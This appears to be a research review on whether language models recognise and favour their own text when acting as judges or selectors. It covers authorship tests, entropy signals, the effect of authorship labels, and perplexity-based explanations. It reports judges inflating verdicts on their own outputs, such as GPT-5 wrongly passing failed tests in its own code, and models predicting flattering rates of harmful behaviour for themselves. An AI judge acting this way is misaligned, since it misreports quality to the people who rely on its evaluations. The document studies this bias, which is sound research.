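Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and answered whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, both below the 90% a model would have scored by always answering no, since it had written only a tenth of the texts.

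The models also had to name the author of each text from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time at both lengths, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four models named themselves. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good writing with GPT and Claude, which resembles the pattern that Davidson and colleagues found.

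These tests show that the models could not reliably report authorship. They are weaker evidence that the models had no information about it, because a yes/no test also measures how readily a model answers yes. Suppose a model says yes to 10 of its own 100 texts and to 9 of 900 texts by others. Its accuracy is 90.1%, compared with 90% for a model that always says no. Yet more than half of its yes answers are right, compared with a tenth if it had chosen texts at random.

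Some of the models' reasoning suggests that this distinction matters. GPT-5 leaned towards no in one case on the ground that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise, and in another it ruled itself out on the ground that GPT-5 did not exist yet. Neither argument depends on the text. A pairwise test avoids part of this problem because the model has to choose one of the texts, which may be why GPT-4 did so much better with pairs of summaries than with single ones.

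### A signal inside the model

A model may also respond differently to its own text without being able to say who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a response in the model's predictions of the next token. They measured the entropy of those predictions, which is

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability of token v. If only two tokens are possible, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. Low entropy means that the model puts most of its probability on very few tokens.

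G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. Llama's answers might have been easier for any model to continue, so they repeated the test with all five models as readers. Each had its lowest entropy on its own text. Overall, they report that entropy is 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own output than on other text.

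The effect depends on the model's size and training. In the comparison with other models' answers, it was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. It was also absent in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had no post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the instruction-tuned version, the effect was largest when the text was in the assistant's own turn. It was smaller but still present when the text was in the user's message, where a judge usually reads candidate answers.

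Part of the effect comes from how predictable each token is. The surprise of a token is its negative log-probability, S = −log p. When a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy, whereas text by another author usually contains more surprising tokens. To see how surprise affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey appended different tokens to the same context and fitted

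(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β,

where H is the entropy before the token and H′ the entropy after it. A token that is more surprising than expected raises the entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. The sensitivity a was similar in all conditions. But β was strongly negative in chat-formatted text, so entropy fell there even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to represent greater surprise, its output entropy rose.

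The entropy signal may therefore partly reflect the wording's familiarity, a rival explanation for self-preference. The signal's existence also doesn't show that a model can use it to answer a question about authorship.

G. and Lindsey tested such explicit reports separately. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer for it with "Haggis is". After finishing the answer, the model had to report whether someone else had written the beginning. Across five such topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one from a question that asked about haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model's report therefore depended on whether the answer matched the topic in its stored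 representation of the question.

They then split the effect of this replacement into a part related to entropy and surprise and a part unrelated to them. The unrelated part reproduced the full effect on the model's report, and the related part alone left the report unchanged. In this task, the model did not use the signal that lowered its entropy when making its explicit report.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar use of earlier internal activity in Claude models. In one example, he inserted the word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's answer, and the model called it an accident. When he also added the internal representation of bread to the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. He stresses that this ability is highly unreliable. A selector that receives finished answers in a new prompt can also make little use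 of it, because it has only the text and not the internal activity that produced it.

Some models can judge authorship from text alone. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised its own text across several tasks, while the base model did poorly. Ackerman and colleagues also found an internal direction they could use to make the model claim or deny authorship. According to G. and Lindsey, a text's predictability was a poor indicator of whether that model would claim to have written it.

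In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct single-sentence news summaries and asked whether it or someone else had written them. The model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. It also gave near zero for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorised and could easily predict, so predictability alone can't explain its answers. But it gave "Me" about the same probability for summaries by its own base model as for its own, so the test may have measured whether the model could have written a summary rather than whether it had.

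The internal signal and the explicit answer are not completely separate, either. In another experiment on the same task, G. altered the model's activity along a direction related to entropy. A strong change throughout the prompt made the model claim nearly every summary, including human ones, or reject nearly all of them, depending on the sign of the change. Altering only the summary's tokens never made it claim human text. The activity that controlled the answer was largely in the surrounding prompt, so a model's claim of authorship may depend on the wording of the request as well as on the candidate.

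Much of the disagreement over self-recognition comes from differences in the task. A model can tell its own text from a person's more easily than from text by nine other models, and it can choose between two texts more easily than it can judge one. The results support the view that at least some models have some ability to recognise text like their own, but not that models can generally identify their own answer among good answers by other models.

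### Wrong verdicts on recognised and unrecognised text

If recognition causes self-preference, a judge should be more lenient towards those of its outputs that it recognises. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked this with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. For programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed when run. The researchers looked only at failed tests and asked how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed:

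self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own code / average rate for code by unrelated models.

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed, or 38.0%, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' code. The ratio of these rates is about 20, and a ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Part of this gap may arise because mistakes in a strong model's code are harder to spot. The ratio still ranged from 5.5 to 12.3 when GPT-5's code was compared with that of three other strong models, using only tests that both GPT-5 and the other model had failed.

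Pombal and colleagues then asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, and grouped each judge's own outputs by its answer. The table shows the combined ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets. Of the other two benchmarks, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about form, such as avoiding commas, and HealthBench tests how well it answers medical questions.

| Benchmark | Outputs the judge recognised | Outputs it didn't recognise |
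|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |

On code, the judges were much more lenient towards their own outputs when they recognised them. They were stricter towards their own outputs that they didn't recognise than towards other models' code. For formal instructions, the intervals for recognised and unrecognised outputs overlap considerably. For medical answers, the judges showed no self-preference even when they recognised their own text, although they were stricter when they didn't.

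The result for code fits the idea that recognition causes leniency, but the causation could also run the other way. Suppose a judge tends to label any program that looks correct to it as its own. It would then label the programs with the least visible mistakes as its own, and those are also the programs it is most likely to pass despite failed tests. The split covers only the judge's own outputs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A useful check would be to test whether the judge is equally lenient towards programs by other models that it wrongly labels as its own. If it is, true authorship isn't the cause, and the explanation must lie in the label or in the features that prompt it.

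### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Researchers can test whether authorship information changes a model's verdict on the same text by stating the author in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recognise its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues repeated their comparison of news summaries with correct labels and with the labels swapped. On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which favoured the other source's summary because it carried their label. The swap made no clear difference for any model on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on XSUM.

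Labels that name a model can also affect scores through the model's reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised the scores that several judges gave, while "Gemini" lowered them. This made Claude appear to favour itself and Gemini appear to undervalue itself, but both may have been responding to the names. Chae and colleagues therefore used only the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model".

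To remove differences in wording, one experiment had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Every element was a ready-made sentence about an event, character, setting or style, so the models wrote nothing themselves. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind 50.7% of selections, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality (how far the elements depend on one another), coherence and how well they would make a story worth telling.

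Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. The average fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave similar scores to almost everything.

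The label experiment used pairs of selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one of its own and one by another model. The judge then rated each selection separately, sometimes with a true label and sometimes with a false one. The "self" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the "self" label. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant, and the label's effect was about the same for both sources.

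Six judges raised their scores for outputs labeled "self" and lowered them for outputs labeled "other", compared with their earlier ratings without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "self", while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but less under "self".

The effect was smaller when Chae and colleagues used full research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "self" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

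The wording of the label also seems to matter. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, showing judges which model had written each of eight answers slightly reduced their bias towards themselves. That prompt named every author, whereas Chae and colleagues distinguished only between the judge and all other authors. The tasks also differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

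Asking a model about itself can shift its answers even when it has no text to judge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they, and capable AI agents in general, would behave in certain ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their predictions about themselves were more flattering but no more accurate than their predictions about agents in general.

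The label experiments are the strongest evidence that stated authorship can change scores, because the researchers changed the label but not the text. They don't show that judges would reach the same conclusion about authorship without it. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, the judges showed little or no self-preference until the prompt identified the author.

### Confidence in authorship among one model's samples

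When one model writes every candidate, they all have the same true author, and a label for the whole pool, such as "here are four of your answers", applies to all of them. If the label gave every candidate an equal bonus, the ranking would not change. The label could still affect the choice if it helped good answers more than poor ones, or changed the weight of different criteria. Chae and colleagues tested whether the label's effect depended on the source, but not whether it depended on the quality of the selection.

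A developer can also mislabel authorship by mistake. When a model revises its answer and then chooses between the old and new versions, the prompt may call one "your answer" and the other "a proposed alternative", even though the model wrote both. Given the results with false labels, this could favour one version regardless of its quality. Neutral names such as "answer A" and "answer B" would remove the difference.

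Without labels, a model's confidence that it wrote a text can still vary from one text to another. G. showed this by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write summaries as different characters. With its normal assistant prompt restored, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. The probability tended to be lower for characters with a larger entropy gap, which is the model's entropy on the summary under the assistant prompt minus its entropy under the character's prompt. The correlation across 22 characters was −0.81.

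Samples in a normal candidate pool differ from each other much less than summaries written in the voices of a librarian and a pirate. For the assistant's own summaries, the average probability of "Me" stayed between 0.85 and 0.88 at temperatures up to 1.0 and collapsed only at 2.5 or above. But this average can hide variation among the summaries. An average of 0.86 could mean the model gave every summary a probability of 0.86, or that it gave 86 of 100 summaries a probability of 1 and the other 14 a probability of 0.

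A rough calculation shows how such variation could affect a ranking. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the selector gives a probability of 0.95 that it wrote the first and 0.50 that it wrote the second. If the score rises linearly with that probability, by 0.43 points from 0 to 1 to match the effect of the labels, the first answer scores 0.43 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.19 points higher on the 7-point scale. That could decide a close comparison but would rarely overturn a clear difference in quality. The calculation is only an illustration, because no one has shown that confidence formed from the text works in the same way as an explicit label.

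The effect may also be weaker when a judge ranks candidates from one model than when it compares outputs from different models. Judges recognised their own text more easily when they could contrast it with text from another source, which a pool from one model doesn't contain. If recognition depends mainly on features that all the samples share, it will raise or lower their scores together.

None of the experiments described here measured whether a model recognised each of several answers it had given to the same prompt. G. compared averages across temperatures and characters, and did not ask the model to choose the best summary. Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's own outputs by whether it recognised them, but those outputs answered different problems, so recognition could have varied with problem difficulty.

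Researchers could test this directly by taking a pool of answers from one model and asking the model, in a separate prompt for each, whether it wrote the answer. They would then have it choose among the answers using a prompt that doesn't mention authorship. If it chose the answers it had claimed most confidently more often than others that were equally correct, recognition might be affecting the choice. They would still need to vary the wording while keeping the content the same, because the answers a model claims most readily may also be closest to its usual style.

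## Whether judges favour text that is familiar to them

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it. According to the familiarity hypothesis, a judge prefers text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. The judge's own text would then benefit most, because it is usually the most predictable text in the comparison. Wataoka and colleagues proposed this explanation after using human votes to measure GPT-4's bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites two papers from 2024. Stureborg and colleagues linked familiarity to inconsistent verdicts, and Oi and colleagues linked a text's likelihood to biased verdicts.

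Training gives some reason to expect judges to favour familiar text. A model learns to assign high probability to a huge collection of text, and later to example conversations. Wataoka and colleagues reason that a text with high perplexity is probably unlike the text that was common in the model's training data, and may come from a field the model hasn't fully learned. They acknowledge that GPT-4 seems to be a counterexample, since it had learned many fields well and still had the largest bias of their eight judges. In the cases they inspected, GPT-4's judgments often differed from the voters' over style rather than facts, for example over whether to state a premise before answering.

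### What perplexity captures

Suppose a judge reads two replies to the question "What is the capital of France?" and assigns their tokens these invented probabilities, counting the comma as a token:

- "The capital is Paris": 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.95
- "Paris, of course": 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.95

The average log-probability per token is −0.22 for the first reply and −1.29 for the second. Changing the sign and taking the exponential gives perplexities of 1.25 and 3.64. Both replies are correct, and the difference in perplexity comes entirely from their wording.

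A preference for low perplexity is not always a bias, because perplexity also depends on content. If the first reply ended in "Lyon", and the judge gave that token a probability of 0.001, the reply's perplexity would rise from 1.25 to 6.94. A judge that preferred the more predictable reply would then be right, because its predictions reflect knowledge about France.

Length also affects perplexity. Adding four tokens that add no information, each with a probability of 0.95, to "Paris, of course" would lower its perplexity from 3.64 to 1.96, making the reply more familiar on average but no better.

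### Predictable answers and human votes

To test the hypothesis, Wataoka and colleagues returned to the pairs of answers in Chatbot Arena. For each judge, they calculated the perplexity of both answers given the user's request and subtracted one from the other. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference and compared how often the judge and human voters picked answer A in each bin.

The judge's rate has to be compared with the human rate because predictable answers may simply be better. Suppose a bin contains 200 pairs, and in each pair answer A is more predictable to the judge than answer B by about the same amount. If human voters picked A in 110 pairs (55%) and the judge picked it in 140 (70%), the hypothesis would concern the 15-point difference.

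Wataoka and colleagues tested six open models from 2023. Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-7b, Koala-13b and OASST-Pythia-12b all favoured answers with lower perplexity, and did so more strongly than the human voters did. StableLM-tuned-alpha-7b showed no clear tendency. The paper's text includes the sixth model, Dolly-v2-12b, among those with the tendency, but a figure caption lists it as an exception.

Wataoka and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the judge had written one of the answers. If authorship mattered in its own right, a judge would pick its own answer more often than another model's answer with the same perplexity advantage. The two rates were similar for all the models except Dolly and StableLM. All six also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to their own answers than to other models' answers. They concluded that perplexity, not authorship, is the essence of self-preference bias.

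That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they never tested the explanation on the judge with the largest bias. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also responded to perplexity more strongly than the voters did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' answers, and the researchers compared the models only with the voters. The split by authorship, which is the main evidence against a separate effect of authorship, therefore comes from four small models.

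The results for those four also don't match their bias scores well. Vicuna-7b and OASST-Pythia-12b favoured predictable text, and their own text was more predictable to them, so under the hypothesis they should favour it. Yet Vicuna-7b's self-preference score was close to zero and OASST-Pythia-12b's was slightly negative. Other preferences may have offset the effect of familiarity, or the bias score may have been too crude to detect it.

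Mistaken votes could account for some of the gap between judges and people. Suppose the more predictable answer really is better in 80% of the pairs in a bin. A perfect judge would pick it 80% of the time, but voters who err in 20% of pairs would pick it only 68% of the time, so the judge would appear too sensitive to perplexity. This explanation is plausible for the Llama 3 models but less convincing for Vicuna-7b, because a weak judge makes many mistakes of its own, which should also pull its rates towards 50%.

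The researchers also observed differences in perplexity rather than creating them, so the pattern does not establish cause. If a judge favours long answers, and long answers have low perplexity, the bins would show the same pattern even if predictability had no influence.

### Self-preference among equally predictable answers

If familiarity fully explains self-preference, the bias should disappear when a judge's own outputs and those of other models are equally predictable to it. Pombal and colleagues checked this in their study of rubrics. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted the outputs of all twelve models into four equal groups by perplexity and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each group. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

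In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61) for code from LiveCodeBench and 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) for medical answers from HealthBench. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence that controlling for perplexity does not remove self-preference. The other three quarters are of little use because judges seldom found their own outputs that unpredictable. In the third quarter for code, for instance, the ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

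The result was different on the third benchmark, IFEval, the test of formal instructions. The ratio in the most predictable quarter was 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03). Before the sorting, all nine judges had ratios above 1 on this benchmark, though most were not statistically significant because they were too close to 1. The small bias on IFEval therefore changed as the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

Even for code, sorting into quarters is a loose control. A judge's own outputs make up a twelfth of the total. If nearly all of them fall in the most predictable quarter, they fill about a third of it. They may be the most predictable third, so they could still be more familiar to the judge than the rest of that quarter. A stricter test would match each of the judge's programs with another model's program of almost the same perplexity.

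The figures also aren't enough to work out how much of the bias on code is due to perplexity. Before the sorting, the nine judges' ratios ranged from 0.83 to 5.97, with a simple average of 1.79. Without GPT-oss-120B, which had the highest ratio, the average is 1.27. The pooled ratio of 1.48 lies between these averages, and Pombal and colleagues pooled the judges differently, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the control reduced the bias.

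Chae and colleagues also object to the hypothesis that judges favour familiar text. They argue that a judge should find its own selections of story elements the most familiar, yet self-preference was not significant after their controls. But they inferred familiarity from the choices and didn't measure perplexity, and a model can often choose a ready-made sentence without finding its wording predictable.

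Their second objection is stronger. Adding a "self" label raised a text's score even though the text hadn't changed, so familiarity with the text can't explain the increase. Familiarity might still affect verdicts when the prompt doesn't say who wrote the text.

Preferences for related models could help separate the two explanations, since a judge didn't write a related model's text but may find it predictable. According to Żatuchin, *Who Judges Matters* found that judges from four open-weight families raised the scores of their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. No judge in that study scored its own output. In Pombal and colleagues' study, GPT-oss-120B wrongly marked failed tests as passed in GPT-5's code at 8.95 times the rate for unrelated models' code, compared with 5.97 times for its own code. True authorship can't explain the higher figure, but the subtlety of GPT-5's mistakes might.

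Żatuchin's own results fit the familiarity hypothesis less easily. When five models chose between product descriptions, they picked GPT-4's version over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked it 36% of the time. If familiarity explained this preference, each model should have preferred its own text most. But the model that wrote a set of descriptions was also the judge that chose them most often in only 4 of 15 cases. Other models' text may have been almost as predictable to each judge as its own, but Żatuchin did not measure perplexity.

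### Choosing between languages

Translation changes how familiar an answer is without changing what it means. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used translation to study how far perplexity explains judges' choices. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Some pairs had one answer in English and the other in another language. Although instructed to ignore the language, most judges leaned towards English answers when the question was in English.

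An exam answer may have high perplexity for a judge only because the judge would have phrased the same answer differently. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues first had the judge answer each question without the options. They then used GPT-4.1 to insert the right and the wrong answer into the judge's phrasing, so that the two versions differed only in the essential words, and calculated perplexity over those words alone.

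They measured the judge's preference as the log-probability of choosing the first answer minus that of choosing the second. They then fitted two regressions. The first used only the difference in log perplexity between the answers, and the second also included the language:

preference = a + b × perplexity difference + language effect + error.

For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, the correlation between preference and perplexity difference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Using the answers' language along with perplexity improved the prediction of preference, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

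The 9% to 16% may be too low. Zhou and colleagues point out that differences in phrasing remained and that they could not check GPT-4.1's versions by hand, so their perplexities contain noise, which weakens the correlation. If only half the variation in the measured perplexities were real, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as −0.5 × √0.5 = −0.35, which is within the range they found. Part of the apparent language effect could then be an unmeasured effect of perplexity.

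The study tests only whether judges favour predictable text, not whether they favour their own, because the exam answers came from a dataset. The results suggest that judges modestly favour predictable text and that other features of an answer also matter. Some of the correlation may be justified, because the right answer is usually more predictable to a judge that can answer the question correctly.

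### Rewriting both answers into one style

Changing the style of an answer gives more direct evidence than sorting answers by perplexity. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. They then had the original models judge the new versions and compared their DBG scores. A DBG score is the win rate the judge gives minus the win rate a panel of other models gives. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test. The table shows the four results they describe in detail. The first two judges rated each other's answers, as did the last two.

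| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 70% |

All four scores fell, to between 39% and 70% of their original values. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that content may too. The reductions for the two larger models are small in absolute terms. On the 500-question test set, the drop from 2.0 to 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct corresponds to about four questions.

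This reading depends on whether the rewriting preserved the content. To check, the researchers converted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers, before and after rewriting, into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted them in two dimensions. The two sets of points largely overlapped. But they can overlap even if individual answers have moved, and such representations mostly capture the topic. Correcting a number or dropping a caveat might barely move a point, yet could change which answer is more helpful. The researchers also checked only one model's answers.

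DeepSeek-V3 could easily have corrected mistakes in a weak model's answers while changing their tone, and that alone could lower the DBG score. Suppose a small model can't tell the answers apart and picks its own half the time, while the panel prefers its answers in 31.3% of pairs. Its DBG score is 18.7 points. If the rewriting improves its answers enough that the panel prefers them in 42.8% of pairs, the score falls to 7.2, even though the small model judges as before. Both scores are Llama-3.1-8B's from the table, but the win rates are invented. Questions with an answer key would allow a better check, because researchers could discard every pair in which the rewriting made a wrong answer right or a right one wrong.

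Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried to make two models more alike. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points against each other, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this, since a model's answers should be more predictable to another model with the same training. But shared training may also make the two models agree about which answers are good, and the researchers did not measure perplexity in either experiment.

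Rewriting answers to reduce this bias requires an extra call for each one and can introduce mistakes. It is also unsuitable when the judge is supposed to assess the writing. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges instead, and giving less weight to a judge's verdict when the answer is unusually predictable to that judge. This preserves the original text but requires token probabilities, which they could not get for GPT-4.

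### The parts of a habitual style

Besides its habits of word choice, a model may tend towards a certain length, format, or way of approaching a problem. Each of these can affect a judge separately, and researchers have studied some more closely than others.

The rewriting experiment, which mainly concerns wording and tone, provides the best evidence that wording matters, though rewriting may have changed the content too. Translation also replaces the wording, but a judge could prefer English without preferring its own usual phrasing.

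To examine the effect of length, Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's own outputs into four groups from shortest to longest. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest programs and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no consistent trend. The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. Harder programming problems also tend to need longer programs, so the difference on LiveCodeBench may have little to do with length itself. Testing this would require varying the length of answers to the same problem.

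None of the experiments described here changed format alone. Rewriting an answer in a humorous style may remove its headings and bullet points along with its usual phrasing, so the results can't separate the effects of format and phrasing. Davidson and colleagues found that the answers models recognised most easily often had unusual formatting, but this doesn't show whether format affects preference.

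The line of reasoning is harder to isolate because it is part of the content. Rewriting could make GPT-4's preface to its list of blue items funnier, but the decision to include a preface would remain. Rephrasing a mathematical solution likewise leaves its method unchanged. The closest test is Chae and colleagues' experiment with story elements, which preserved each model's habitual choices but removed its wording. Its null result may not apply to reasoning, because choosing characters and settings for a story is quite different from choosing a way to solve an equation.

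### Familiar and unfamiliar samples from one model

Every answer in a candidate pool has the same author, but some answers may be more familiar to the model than others. If "The capital is Paris" and "Paris, of course" are both complete replies from the same model, the probabilities above imply that it produces the first 41% of the time and the second 0.57% of the time. A pool of 128 samples would contain about 53 copies of the first, and roughly half of such pools would contain the second. In those pools, the selector would be ranking two correct answers of its own with perplexities of 1.25 and 3.64. A preference for familiar text could therefore affect their ranking, but a fixed bonus for the model's own text could not, because both answers would receive it.

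None of the studies described here measured how a selector's preference varies with perplexity among several of its own answers to the same prompt, so they do not show whether it favours the more familiar ones.

A relation between models can even reverse within one model. Consider six invented answers to one question, scored by the same judge:

| Author | Perplexity of each answer | Score of each answer |
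|---|---|---|
| The judge | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Another model | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4, 5, 6 |

Across all six answers, the correlation between perplexity and score is −0.79, so the judge appears to favour familiar (low-perplexity) text. But among the judge's own three answers, the least familiar scores highest. The judge may favour direct openings, which it always writes and the other model never does. This would raise the scores of all its own answers equally, and the differences among them could depend on something else, such as a specific detail that makes an answer both better and less predictable.

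Even if the relation has the same direction within one model, it may be weaker, because samples from one model usually differ less in perplexity than answers from several. Let r be the correlation across a varied set of answers, and let u be the spread of perplexity in the pool divided by the spread in that set. If the relation is linear, with the same slope and the same amount of noise in both, the correlation within the pool is

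r_pool = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

A correlation of −0.35, the middle of the range for M-Prometheus-14B, would shrink to −0.09 in a pool with a quarter of the spread in perplexity. Perplexity would then account for less than 1% of the variation in the selector's preferences. A higher temperature, or a question that the model can answer in several different ways, would widen the spread and make the effect easier to detect.

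## What cancels when every candidate is the model's own

A fixed own-text bonus and a taste for familiar wording have different effects on a model's choice among its own samples, and a little algebra separates them. Chen, Wang and colleagues derived their DBG score by treating a judge's score as roughly the quality of the answer plus the judge's bias towards it. Splitting that bias into two parts gives

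score = quality + b (if the selector wrote the answer) + w × familiarity + noise.

Here b is the fixed own-text bonus, and w is the weight the selector gives to familiarity. Familiarity is the average log-probability per token, so it is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more predictable text. A selector whose choices don't depend on familiarity has a w of 0.

The equation is an illustration. None of the studies described so far has fitted it to a selector's choices, and the numbers in the examples below are invented.

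### Why the fixed bonus drops out

If the selector wrote every answer in the pool, every score contains the same b. The bonus raises the highest score, but the same answer still has it. In a pairwise choice between answers A and B, the verdict depends on the difference between their scores. Leaving out the noise, that is

If a model scores each output as quality + b + w × familiarity, where b is a fixed bonus for its own outputs, then b cancels when the model compares two of its own outputs, A and B. The difference between their scores is (quality_A + b + w × familiarity_A) − (quality_B + b + w × familiarity_B) = (quality_A − quality_B) + w × (familiarity_A − familiarity_B), which still includes any weighted difference in familiarity.

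When both candidates are the model's own, each gets the same bonus b, so the bonuses cancel, while the difference in familiarity remains. In the version by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the judge's probability of picking A depends only on this difference, so b doesn't change the odds there either.

The bonus doesn't have to be constant to cancel. Landesberg proves in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the winner unchanged, so a selector that multiplied all its own scores by 1.2 would make the same choice as one that didn't.

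Landesberg also splits each score into the average for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average. Only the deviations affect which candidate wins. In his main test, GPT-5 scored four answers by Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts, and 74% of the variance in its scores was between prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. GPT-5 wasn't judging its own text, but the same split applies when a model ranks only its own answers, and b is then entirely part of the average.

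Part of the familiarity term also cancels. If all of a model's samples are more predictable to it than other models' answers are, they share that advantage, and only the differences in familiarity within the pool remain. A between-model comparison counts the shared advantage as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They assume in their regression that judges and people have the same preferences about length and style, and a judge's preference that people don't share can distort the estimate of how much it favors its own text.

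A judge's measured self-preference is therefore a poor guide to w. A judge with a large b could still rank its own samples fairly. If b is negative and offsets the judge's preference for familiar text, the judge could show no self-preference against other models' outputs but still misrank its own samples.

The bonus can't be measured from a pool of the model's own answers either, because it looks the same as general leniency.

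### A pool of four answers

Suppose a model samples four answers to a question and only answer A is correct. The other three earn some credit for clear writing and partly correct reasoning. The selector has b = 0.3 and w = 0.5, and there is no noise.

| Answer | Quality | Familiarity | w × familiarity | Score without b | Score with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.80 | −1.1 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
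| B | 0.60 | −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.9 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

B wins with or without the bonus. A has the higher quality, but its wording is so much less familiar that it ends up 0.05 behind.

A beats B only if 0.80 − 1.1w is greater than 0.60 − 0.6w, so w must be below 0.4. A also beats C and D at any such weight. The limit of 0.4 is A's lead in quality (0.20) divided by its deficit in familiarity (0.50). If the deficit were only 0.10, A would win at any weight below 2. The same selector can therefore do well on a pool of similarly worded answers and badly on a more varied one.

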